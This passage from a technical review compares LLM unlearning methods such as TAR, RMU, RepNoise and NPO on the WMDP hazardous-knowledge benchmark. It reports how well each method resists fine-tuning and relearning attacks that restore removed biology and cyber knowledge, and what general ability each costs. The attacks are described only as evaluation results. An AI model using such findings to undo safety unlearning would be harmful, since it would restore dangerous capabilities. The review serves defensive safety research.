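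TAR also protects best against the kinds of fine-tuning it simulated during training. An earlier version left out one kind, and average biology accuracy after fine-tuning was 44.9%. Including it lowered the average to 35.2%, and accuracy after that kind of fine-tuning fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as proof that they can fix weaknesses one at a time, but it also means that the 35.2% is an average over tests they chose themselves. Protection still varied across those tests.

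After another team examined the method, Tamirisa and colleagues found hazardous text in their retain set and a software fault that had made some test runs resemble training runs too closely. They retrained the models, repeated each test with three seeds, and revised their published numbers. Protection held across seeds in runs of the standard length but varied in longer ones.

Training against tampering is also computationally demanding. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs (Nvidia data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each) to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and they list scaling to larger models as an open problem.

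### Is RMU+LAT more durable than RMU?

Fan, Wang and colleagues found that, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most methods designed for durability resisted further training better than the methods they build on. The exception was RMU+LAT, which did not consistently improve on RMU.

They attribute this to LAT giving only local robustness. When they plotted the prediction loss on the forget set around each unlearned model, TAR's surface was noticeably smoother than RMU+LAT's, which had irregular dips. They compare this to an older dispute over image classifiers, in which a defence that worked on a model's logits seemed strong until other researchers found that it left the loss landscape rough.

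The argument is plausible because LAT prepares the model for small changes to the activations at one point in the network, while fine-tuning can make large changes to the weights everywhere. But the evidence for it is limited. Plots of this kind show only two directions in a space of eight billion dimensions, and Fan, Wang and colleagues compare only two methods, which differ in many other ways. TAR's surface may be smooth partly because its model predicts the forget text badly at almost all nearby weight settings. A better test would add smoothing to RMU+LAT and see whether durability improves.

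The disagreement with Sheshadri and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because their biology gain was within the noise and their cybersecurity gain existed before any relearning.

### Removing the information: RepNoise

RepNoise simulates nothing. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that fine-tuning restores harmful abilities quickly because the activations still encode the harmful text, even in a model that no longer acts on it. Their loss has three parts:

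$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the prediction loss on harmless text, and the ascent term is the prediction loss on harmful text, which training raises. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. If the activations had the same distribution as the noise for every input, they would carry no information about the text, and later layers could not recover any. RMU sends all hazardous tokens to one point for a similar reason, but only at a single layer, while RepNoise applies its noise term throughout the network.

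Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on harmful question-answering and toxic writing. In the first task, a classifier rated the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six tests. Without the noise term, it reached as high as 0.77, so most of the protection comes from that term.

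Tamirisa and colleagues did not find the same protection. After fine-tuning, the RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of harmful requests in their tests, and an ordinary refusal-trained model complied with 72.5%. Both teams tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B but fine-tuned on different data, and Rosati and colleagues claim resistance only to the kind of harmful data used in the defence. Neither result involves WMDP. Gandikota and colleagues measured RepNoise's WMDP scores before any relearning, so the scores don't show how much of its forgetting would last.

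### Unlearning in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so relearning any part of the set switches the mechanism off. Layered Unlearning is meant to create a separate mechanism at each stage of training. It splits the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first forgets A while training to keep B and C, then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three.

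In a toy classification task, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but to only 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%, so the protection worked in only one direction. On WMDP, with Zephyr-7B, layering made RMU more resistant with the same asymmetry and helped SimNPO less. Putting the most dangerous material in the first part would make sense, although someone who already has that material could still recover the rest. The protection also shrank when Qian and colleagues changed the type of text used for relearning. They accepted any unlearned model that lost up to 10% of its accuracy on the retain set, a generous allowance given that RMU usually loses a point or two.

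### The price of a lasting point

Tamirisa and colleagues report enough data to calculate the tradeoff for TAR in biology at two settings of λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. The calculation for the SAM methods uses Fan, Liu and colleagues' scores for the original Zephyr-7B, 65 in biology and 59 on MMLU, and the two heaviest fine-tuning tests.

| Method | Model | MMLU points lost | Lasting suppression, biology | MMLU points per lasting point |
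|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | Llama-3-8B | 1.8 | 9.2 | 0.20 |
| RMU | Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 5.6 | 0.27 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | Llama-3-8B | 4.8 | 30.6 | 0.16 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | Llama-3-8B | 12.6 | 35.3 | 0.36 |
| RMU+SAM | Zephyr-7B | 2 | 5–6 | 0.3–0.4 |
| NPO+SAM | Zephyr-7B | 17 | 10–24 | 0.7–1.7 |

The Llama and Zephyr rows come from different fine-tuning tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Among the Llama rows, RMU and LLMU lose little MMLU accuracy per point of lasting suppression, but they achieve very little suppression. TAR achieves several times as much, and its MMLU loss depends on how strongly the developer applies it. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 added 4.7 points of suppression and lowered MMLU by 7.8 points. That is a loss of about 1.7 MMLU points per point of suppression, ten times the average for the first 30.6. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the gain as nearly 10%,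 which is roughly right as a proportion of the remaining accuracy but could be misread as twice as many points. They chose the higher setting for their main results, but many developers would probably prefer the lower one.

TAR loses more MMLU points per point of lasting suppression in cybersecurity (0.42) and chemistry (0.57) than in biology, largely because the original model knew less in those areas and TAR had less to suppress. RMU+LAT can be compared only with plain RMU. It loses 1.2 more points of MMLU than RMU and gains 7.3 points of lasting suppression in biology and 4.0 in cybersecurity. That is 0.16 MMLU points per point of suppression in biology, if the gain there is real, and 0.30 in cybersecurity.

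TAR probably loses more general ability than any of these figures show. Its MMLU figures exclude the subjects closest to the removed field, where unlearning usually does the most damage, and Fan, Wang and colleagues found that TAR did much worse than RMU on tasks that require written answers.

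## How do the methods rank when one team runs them all?

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few rivals. Scores from separate papers are hard to combine because each team chooses its own model, training texts, settings and amount of training. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which presents a shared codebase for running many unlearning methods, attributes the shortage of broad comparisons to the work of re-implementing other teams' methods and aligning the metrics. As a result, researchers often test a new method on a single benchmark. A team that runs every method itself removes most of the differences in setup, but it has to tune methods that other people invented, and a poor setting can make a good method look bad.

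Two teams have run large comparisons of this kind on WMDP. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and unlearned only biology.

### Eight methods with eight checkpoints each

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, ELM, RR, TAR and the newer PullBack & proJect (PB&J). The team trained each method on 1,600 passages from the biology forget set, with up to 1,600 passages of Wikitext as the retain set, all at most 512 tokens long. PB&J searches for projections of the model's activations that most reduce its performance on the forget set while changing its output on general text as little as possible.

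The team saved each model at eight evenly spaced points in training and reported the checkpoint with the best overall score. This is fairer than testing only the final model, because a method that overshoots by the end of training can still do well at an earlier checkpoint. It also makes every method look slightly better than it is, because the team chose the checkpoint using the same tests it reported.

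Che and colleagues started with the settings from earlier work and adjusted them until unlearning progressed gradually and ended with a high score. Some of the final settings are far from the originals. For RMU, they used a c of 20 and an α of 90, while Li and colleagues had used 6.5 and 1,200 on Zephyr-7B. The larger c may explain why RMU lowered biology accuracy to 26% for Che and colleagues but only to 46.2% for Gandikota and colleagues, who used the same model with a c of 6.5.

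Che and colleagues trained TAR for 3,200 simulated fine-tuning steps (200 outer steps with 16 simulated steps in each), while Tamirisa and colleagues, who invented the method, used 48,000. Che and colleagues partly made up for this by adding the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, which brought the total to 65 models.

The team also had a stake in some of the methods. Rohit Gandikota is the lead author of ELM, Domenic Rosati is the lead author of RepNoise, and Aidan Ewart helped to develop RMU+LAT. None of the team worked on RR, which ranked first.

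### The unlearning score

The table gives the best checkpoint for each method, ordered by unlearning score. WMDP, MMLU and AGIEval scores are percentages, and MT-Bench is out of 10.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench | AGIEval | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 70 | 64 | 7.8 | 41 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26 | 61 | 7.6 | 44 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 59 | 7.6 | 37 | 0.95 |
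| PB&J | 31 | 63 | 7.8 | 40 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 59 | 6.8 | 42 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 59 | 7.1 | 37 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 60 | 7.1 | 39 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 52 | 1.3 | 32 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 54 | 1.2 | 31 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score combines forgetting and general ability in one number:

$$S(M') = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{W(M) - 0.25}, \qquad U = \tfrac14\,\text{MMLU} + \tfrac14\,\text{AGIEval} + \tfrac12\,\frac{\text{MT-Bench}}{10}$$

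Here M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one, W is WMDP biology accuracy, and U is a weighted average of the three tests of general ability. All accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the drop in accuracy on hazardous questions, and the second is the drop in general ability. The denominator is the original model's WMDP accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses randomly on WMDP but loses no general ability scores 1. Che and colleagues gave MT-Bench half the weight in U because it is the only one of the three tests that measures fluency.

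For the original model, U is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78, or 0.6525. The same sum gives 0.5925 for RMU and 0.2725 for TAR. The two scores are then:

$$S(\text{RMU}) = \frac{(0.70 - 0.26) - (0.6525 - 0.5925)}{0.45} = \frac{0.44 - 0.06}{0.45} \approx 0.84$$

$$S(\text{TAR}) = \frac{(0.70 - 0.28) - (0.6525 - 0.2725)}{0.45} = \frac{0.42 - 0.38}{0.45} \approx 0.09$$

TAR removed nearly as much biology accuracy as RMU, but its loss of general ability cancelled almost all of the gain. The numerators of their scores differ by 0.34, of which MT-Bench accounts for 0.28, AGIEval about 0.03, WMDP 0.02 and MMLU about 0.01.

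A wholly broken model scores about zero under this formula, because a model that guessed on all the multiple-choice tests and got the lowest possible mark on MT-Bench would lose slightly more general ability than hazardous knowledge.

The formula is also flawed because the score keeps rising when WMDP accuracy falls below 25%, so a model that reliably avoided the right answers would score higher than one that had forgotten them. This makes no practical difference in the table, where the lowest accuracy is ELM's 24%.

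### The ranking without the fluency test

Many papers measure general ability with MMLU alone, so the table below shows the score recalculated with U equal to MMLU accuracy. Che and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from the rounded values above.

| Method | Score as published | Score with MMLU only |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.87 |
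| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.71 |

On MMLU alone, TAR's score rises from 0.09 to about 0.71 and GradDiff's from 0.17 to about 0.73. The gap between RR and TAR shrinks from 0.87 to 0.20, so fluency accounts for most of the original gap. The order hardly changes, and GradDiff and TAR still rank last, but they now score only slightly below RMU+LAT. On MT-Bench, where the lowest possible mark is 1, they received 1.3 and 1.2, so the judge found almost nothing of value in their replies. Che and colleagues also read the models' output and found that both often struggled with basic fluency.

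The half weight on MT-Bench is a matter of judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the three tests counted equally, TAR would still score only about 0.30 and RMU about 0.87.

GradDiff's best checkpoint scored 0.17. A model that had lost 20 points of biology accuracy and no general ability would score 0.44, so none of GradDiff's eight checkpoints came close. Its replies seem to break down about as early as its biology knowledge does, and stopping training sooner would not have helped much. Its settings may partly explain the low score. Che and colleagues put a weight of 14 on its forget loss, while Fan, Wang and colleagues put the extra weight on the retain loss in their comparison.

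The choice of tests can also decide which methods look best. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares RMU, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and DPO with a new representation method, RAd, on WMDP and MMLU. RAd lost about 2.5 to 3.5 points on MMLU, and NPO and SimNPO lost 1 to 1.5 points less than RAd. Gradient ascent lost 4 to 6 points and DPO lost 3.5 to 4. In Fan, Liu and colleagues' run on Zephyr-7B, NPO and SimNPO lost 11 to 15 points on MMLU. The two studies used different retain losses, which could explain much of the difference. Small MMLU losses also don't show that NPO avoided the damage to fluency that Che and colleagues found with GradDiff.

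TAR ranks last partly because the unlearning score leaves out durability, which is TAR's main benefit. When Che and colleagues tried to restore the biology knowledge, TAR's accuracy rose only to 36%, while the other seven methods ended at 57% or more.

Che and colleagues also compared WMDP scores with scores on a separate test of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on the paper. Across the 65 models, the correlation was 0.64, so WMDP accuracy accounts for about 40% of the variation on the other test. This is reasonable support for using WMDP to rank models, but it leaves a lot unexplained. The 65 models are also not independent, because most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs.

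### Twelve methods in three families

Fan, Wang and colleagues compared twelve methods, grouped by what the forget loss does. In their survey, they found that five of these methods (GradDiff, NPO, RR, DPO and IDK+AP) had no WMDP results in the papers that introduced them. None of the papers that introduced the twelve methods had used free-text answers to measure forgetting on WMDP.

| Family | What training does on hazardous text | Methods | Best in family |
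|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven optimization | Moves the model's predictions away from the original's | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | SimNPO |
| Representation misalignment | Changes the internal activations | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR | RMU |
| Rejection-based unlearning | Trains the model towards a refusal | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | DPO |

NPO+IRM, from Changsheng Wang and colleagues, adds a penalty to NPO that is meant to preserve the unlearning when someone later trains the model on an unrelated task. ELM doesn't fit neatly into its family of methods, because only its fluency loss contains anything like a refusal.

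The general recipe was 125 training steps with four passages in each. Fan, Wang and colleagues searched over these settings:

| Setting | Methods | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | General recipe | 0.00001 to 0.00005 |
| Retain weight λ | General recipe | 1 to 5 |
| β | NPO, SimNPO, DPO, IDK+AP | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Size of weight disturbance ρ | NPO+SAM | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Weight of the added penalty | NPO+IRM | 0.1 to 2 |

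For the remaining methods, which include RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR and ELM, they copied the settings from Che and colleagues. The comparisons are therefore not independent, since any mistake in Che and colleagues' tuning carries over. The output-based methods also got a new search for settings while the activation-based ones did not, although the borrowed settings came from a search on the same model.

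The range for β covers very different versions of NPO. If every token in a 200-token passage has become 10% less likely, the NPO weight is 0.22 with β at 0.1 but 0.90 with β at 0.01, which is almost gradient ascent. NPO slows down sooner at larger values of β, and the search stopped at 0.1, so this range may have made NPO look more destructive than it has to be.

### How Fan, Wang and colleagues combined the measures

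They measured forgetting with WMDP biology accuracy and the entailment score. The multiple-choice tests of general ability were MMLU, MathQA (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The tests that needed written answers were GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems) and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its reply. They did not use MT-Bench or AGIEval.

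The 2025 version of the paper averaged the scores themselves. A method's forgetting score was the mean of its WMDP accuracy and its entailment score, and its general ability score was the mean of its multiple-choice and written results. These averages mix different scales. Full forgetting would lower WMDP accuracy by 45 points, from 70% to the guessing level of 25%, but would lower the entailment score by 70 points, from 0.70 to zero. The entailment score therefore affects the average more than its equal weight suggests.

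The revised version averages ranks instead. Ranking the twelve methods on each measure puts every measure on the same scale, but it loses the size of the gaps between methods. In Che and colleagues' table, RMU would rank sixth on MT-Bench with 6.8 and GradDiff seventh with 1.3. They would be one place apart, as they would be if their scores differed by half a point, even though RMU's model works and GradDiff's is broken.

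Averages can hide damage in the raw scores too. The 2025 version describes NPO and RMU as similar on the multiple-choice tests of general ability, although MMLU accuracy was 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU. If the two methods had done equally well on TruthfulQA and MathQA, the 14-point gap on MMLU would shrink to less than 5 points in the average.

Fan, Wang and colleagues ranked the methods on forgetting and general ability together, placing the activation-based family first, the refusal family second and the output-based family last. The output-based family generally did best on forgetting, on both multiple-choice and free-text measures, but it lost too much general ability. The refusal family had the weakest multiple-choice results. DPO ranked first in that family because it kept most of the original model's ability on the free-text tests, an advantage that did not show up on MMLU.

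SimNPO's win within its family calls for more caution than RMU's or DPO's. Members of the team invented three of the family's five methods: SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM. There is no sign that they favoured their own work overall, since they ranked the whole family last. But the comparison within the family is uneven, because NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM give up some performance for durability, which this ranking doesn't measure. NPO+IRM also trains on GSM8K problems, and GSM8K is one of the two written tests of general ability, so its score on that test may be inflated.

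Fan, Wang and colleagues also tested NPO and RMU after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. At four bits per weight, RMU's WMDP accuracy was 26% and its MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. NPO stayed at 28% on WMDP and 46% on MMLU. Quantization cut RMU's lead in general ability, as measured by MMLU, from 14 points to 10.

### Why RR and RMU change places

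Che and colleagues rank RR above RMU, but Fan, Wang and colleagues name RMU as the strongest method in the family that contains both. Different weightings can't explain this disagreement. In Che and colleagues' table, RR ties RMU on WMDP and scores higher on MMLU, MT-Bench and AGIEval, so it would rank higher under any positive weights. The disagreement must come from different tests or from differences between the trained models.

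The difference in tests is the more likely cause. In Che and colleagues' results, RR leads RMU by 0.05 in the numerator of the unlearning score, and 0.04 of that comes from MT-Bench, where RR scored 7.6 and RMU 6.8. Fan, Wang and colleagues did not run MT-Bench. Without it, RR leads by only two points each on MMLU and AGIEval, and the tests that Fan, Wang and colleagues used instead could easily favour RMU by as much.

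The two methods are also hard to separate on forgetting. RMU's entailment score was 0.16, and its uncertainty interval overlaps with RR's. Averaging ranks makes the order of such close methods fragile, because a trivial difference in score can move a method up one place, and a small difference can move it up several if other methods score in between. Fan, Wang and colleagues show the ranks only in a chart, so the size of RMU's lead is unclear.

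The models probably differed as well. Fan, Wang and colleagues took their settings from Che and colleagues, so tuning is unlikely to differ, but the amount of training may. Training for 125 steps of four passages covers 500 hazardous passages, while Che and colleagues used 1,600. Che and colleagues also picked the best of eight checkpoints, using a score that gave fluency half the weight. That could have helped RR if its fluency varied more during training.

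RR and RMU appear about equally good at removing measured biology knowledge from this model. In Che and colleagues' results, RR scored higher on conversation (7.6 against 6.8 on MT-Bench), but RMU's unlearning was more durable, with biology accuracy returning to 57% against 66% for RR. Both differences come from a single training run of each method.

### Cybersecurity

Neither team trained any model to forget cybersecurity. Methods are harder to rank on that field because the original models know less of it and the knowledge overlaps more with ordinary computing. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports a smaller comparison that covers both fields. Its five methods include OrthoGrad, from Aviv Shamsian and colleagues, which adjusts the forget gradient so each step interferes less with the retain examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B,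 in percentages.

| Method | Biology | MMLU, biology run | Cybersecurity | MMLU, cybersecurity run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 49.0 | 36.2 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 37.1 | 27.6 | 37.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 53.8 | 27.6 | 41.1 |

In cybersecurity, only ELM lost fewer points on MMLU (6.2) than on the hazardous questions (14.3). RMU lost 17.9 points on the hazardous questions and 37.1 on MMLU, which put its MMLU score below chance. ELM, NPO and SimNPO have identical MMLU scores in the biology and cybersecurity results, so Diamant and colleagues may have trained a single model on both fields. If so, the MMLU loss comes from forgetting in both fields, and comparing it with the cybersecurity loss alone makes these three methods look less selective than they are.

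RMU's MMLU accuracy after biology unlearning was surprisingly low in Diamant and colleagues' run, at 40%, against 59% in Che and colleagues' run and 60% in Fan, Wang and colleagues' run. RMU did much better in Diamant and colleagues' test on Zephyr-7B, where its inventors had already found good settings. It lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 41.8% to 30.4% and lost about one point on MMLU, while ELM reached 29.3% and lost about six. RMU was therefore ahead of ELM on Zephyr-7B, although ELM was clearly ahead on the other model.

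Settings are the most likely reason. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which ran most of its baselines at a framework's default settings, reports MMLU accuracy of 23% to 27% for GradDiff, NPO and RMU, no better than guessing. In that paper, RMU and gradient ascent have the same cybersecurity accuracy, 26.57%, and RMU has the same figure in Diamant and colleagues' Llama results. The simplest explanation is that all three models give the same letter to every question, and that this letter is correct 26.57% of the time. Results like these reflect a failed training run more than the method itself, so a ranking that includes them is weak evidence of which method is better.

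### Larger models and repeated runs

Che and colleagues acknowledge that all their models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and that other models may behave differently. Fan, Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, but with only two methods. Li and colleagues ran RMU on models of 34 billion parameters and more, and Gandikota and colleagues ran ELM on one of 70 billion, but neither team ran competing methods at that size. Nobody has yet shown that the methods rank the same on an 8-billion-parameter model as on one several times larger.

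Neither team repeated its training with different random seeds. This matters especially for RMU, which draws its target direction at random at the start of each run, and for RepNoise, which trains towards random noise. Even without that variation, an accuracy near 26% on the 1,273 biology questions has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, or roughly 0.05 on the unlearning score. That is several times the gap between RR and ELM (0.96 and 0.95) or between PB&J and RMU (0.85 and 0.84), and close to the gap between RMU and RepNoise (0.84 and 0.78). The gap between any of these methods and GradDiff or TAR is much larger and is not in doubt.

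## Which reported gains survive when other teams run the methods?

In each of the two large comparisons, a single team ran every method. Many smaller papers run only RMU and NPO, usually as baselines for a new method, and together their scores serve as an unplanned replication study. Each team chose its own settings, so where their scores agree, the result probably isn't due to one team's tuning.

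Two papers add most to the scores already given. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* trains RMU and several preference-based methods with the same recipe, then tests whether the unlearned models can still answer ordinary questions that contain a word from the forget texts. Its first author, Huu-Tien Dang, also led the Adaptive RMU paper. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect general ability during unlearning and tests it on top of six existing methods, including RMU and NPO.

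### RMU on Zephyr-7B

The table shows RMU's scores on Zephyr-7B from six papers, in percentages. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scores about 64 in biology, 44 in cybersecurity and 58 to 59 on MMLU.

| Paper | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Dang and colleagues | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| Fan, Liu and colleagues | 32 | – | 57 |
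| *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* | 28.0 | 28.6 | 57.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, *GRU* | 26 | 31 | 41 |

Five of the six MMLU scores for RMU are within a point of each other, and the RMU baseline in the DUET paper (57.2) is close to them. Biology accuracy varies more, from 28 to 32 in those five papers, but each biology score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Scores also vary within the random-perturbation paper, where two tables give RMU's MMLU score as 56.8 and 57.0 and its average WMDP score as 28.2 and 28.7.

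This is good confirmation of Li and colleagues' result on Zephyr-7B, but mostly for the settings they published. The random-perturbation paper, for example, uses those settings without searching for new ones.

The exception is the *GRU* paper, where RMU lost 17 points on MMLU. Wang and colleagues set α, the weight on the retain loss, to 100 instead of 1,200. They say the official code had sensitivity problems and the lower value kept training stable. With α at 100, the model's activations on ordinary text can drift twelve times as far, in squared distance, for the same penalty.

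A low α is the most likely cause of the damage, but the training schedule may also have contributed. Che and colleagues used a similar α of 90, with a larger c, and did much less harm to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though picking the best checkpoint would have hidden some of the damage. For WMDP, Wang and colleagues describe 20 steps of 32 passages at a learning rate of 0.000004, whereas the random-perturbation paper used 500 steps of four passages at a learning rate more than ten times higher. Running RMU on the *GRU* schedule with α at 1,200 would separate the effect of α from that of the schedule.

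Copying Li and colleagues' published row would have been fairer than rerunning the baseline. Researchers usually prefer a rerun because it uses the same scoring script as the new method, but differences in scoring between papers seem to move Zephyr-7B's scores by about a point, while the change of settings moved MMLU by 16 points.

### NPO on Zephyr-7B

NPO's results vary much more between runs. In the table below, the retain loss weight is the λ from the earlier formulas, and all scores are percentages.

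| Paper | Retain loss | Steps | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *GRU* | none | 20 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, *GRU* | prediction loss | 20 | 27.1 | 34.9 | 47.2 |
| Fan, Liu and colleagues | prediction loss, weight 5 | 125 | 26 | – | 44 |
| *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* | KL, weight 50 | 500 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
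| Same paper | MSE, weights 5 and 20 | 500 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 56.2 |

All five NPO runs brought biology accuracy close to guessing, but MMLU ended between 30 and 56. In the DUET paper, NPO with a retain loss barely changed biology accuracy. NPO's published scores on this model therefore range from almost no unlearning to the loss of most general ability.

The methods in the last two rows nearly match RMU, which scored 57.0 on MMLU in the same paper. NPO with the KL retain loss scored 1.2 points lower than RMU on MMLU and slightly lower on WMDP, averaged over the two fields (27.2 against 28.7). The methods were also nearly tied on eight other tests of reasoning, reading and truthfulness. NPO with the KL loss stayed within about two points of the original model on seven and gained four points on TruthfulQA. However, the preference-based methods did much worse than RMU on questions containing a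 word from the forget texts.

### Why the NPO runs disagree

The clearest cause is the retain loss. In the *GRU* runs, adding the prediction loss on ordinary text raised NPO's MMLU score from 30.3 to 47.2. Some of that gain came from weaker unlearning, since accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions also rose by seven points.

The type of retain loss could matter too. The prediction loss rewards the model for predicting the retain texts well, so it pulls on the weights from the first step, even before unlearning has done any harm. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the random-perturbation paper uses it to keep the new model's predictions close to the original's. Its MSE version is the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

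$$\ell_{\text{MSE}} = \lVert \log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Both losses are zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and grow only as the model drifts. RMU's retain loss works the same way on activations.

But the KL retain loss does not seem to be better in general. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, Wang and colleagues ran NPO with each type of retain loss on two models and two sizes of forget set. The prediction loss preserved more general ability in all four cases, by as much as 0.475 to 0.311. TOFU may favour the prediction loss because its retain set has the same question-and-answer form as its forget set. Still, the result makes it unlikely that switching to KL alone recovered ten points of MMLU on WMDP.

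The weight is a stronger candidate. The random-perturbation paper searched seven values, from 5 to 100, for each of the two fields, and settled on 50 for both with KL. Fan, Liu and colleagues fixed theirs at 5. These numbers are not directly comparable because KL and the prediction loss have different scales, but the search tried 49 combinations for NPO. RMU used the settings its inventors had found for Zephyr-7B, so each method was tuned on that model, which NPO usually had not been.

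The number of layers updated also differs, and Fan, Liu and colleagues gave this as the reason NPO loses more general ability. The random-perturbation paper comes close to testing this explanation. It updates only three layers, to save memory, and sets the unlearning layer to 7 for every method. NPO lost only two or three points of MMLU in this set-up, as the explanation predicts. But the paper also changed the retain loss and its weight, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from updating fewer layers. Running NPO with the KL loss on all 32 layers would settle this.

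The runs with 500 training steps kept more general ability than those with 20 or 125, so more steps do not explain the damage. The 500-step runs also removed knowledge of two fields at once, while Fan, Liu and colleagues removed only biology. Step counts are a poor measure of training because the learning rates and batch sizes also differ.

Teams cut and clean the WMDP corpora in their own ways, but small differences in the forget texts probably matter little. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B with words hidden at random, with every passage paraphrased by a language model, and with paraphrases that carried a hidden statistical watermark. Unlearning worked about as well as on the clean texts, and weakened noticeably only when they hid more than about 30% of the tokens.

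They suggest that a few words carrying the central meaning drive the forgetting, and that these words mostly survive rewriting. The study kept the broad form of the data, so it does not conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that turning the corpora into questions and answers improved unlearning. It shares authors with the SimNPO paper, so it is not a fully independent check on how NPO behaves.

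### A possible reason for the near-tie

The random-perturbation paper offers a theoretical reason why NPO and RMU might end up in the same place. If RMU's disturbance of the activations is a small random vector v, with mean zero and variance μ in each direction, then the expected loss on hazardous text is approximately:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(z + v)\big] \approx \ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_z^2\, \ell(z)\big)$$

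Here z is the original activation, and the last term adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. If the loss curves upwards around z, the term is positive, so random noise in the activations raises the loss on average. On this view, RMU's noise indirectly raises the loss, which NPO does directly.

The derivation fits RMU loosely at best. RMU's target is a fixed vector of length 6.5 whose entries are all positive, so the disturbance is neither small nor centred on zero. The paper does provide some evidence for the general idea. Layer 8, the first layer after the trained ones, reacted much less to added noise after both kinds of unlearning, and the loss on WMDP questions generally rose after RMU.

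The choice of layers is a simpler reason to expect NPO and RMU to behave similarly. When training can change only layers 5 to 7, the 25 layers above them stay the same, so NPO can lower the probability of hazardous text only by disturbing early activations, much as RMU does.

### Beyond Zephyr-7B

The near-tie weakens on other models. The random-perturbation paper repeated its RMU and NPO runs on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using the KL retain loss for NPO. The table lists these runs beside those by Fan, Wang and colleagues and by Diamant and colleagues. The WMDP columns show the average of biology and cybersecurity in the first three rows and biology alone in the other two.

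| Model and paper | RMU, WMDP | NPO, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | NPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* | 28.7 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B, same paper | 31.7 | 29.3 | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, same paper | 31.4 | 27.9 | 60.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fan, Wang and colleagues | 27 | 28 | 60 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues | 25.0 | 29.5 | 40.2 | 49.0 |

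RMU kept 1.2 to 14 points more general ability than NPO in four of the five rows. The exception is the run by Diamant and colleagues, in which RMU seems to have been badly tuned.

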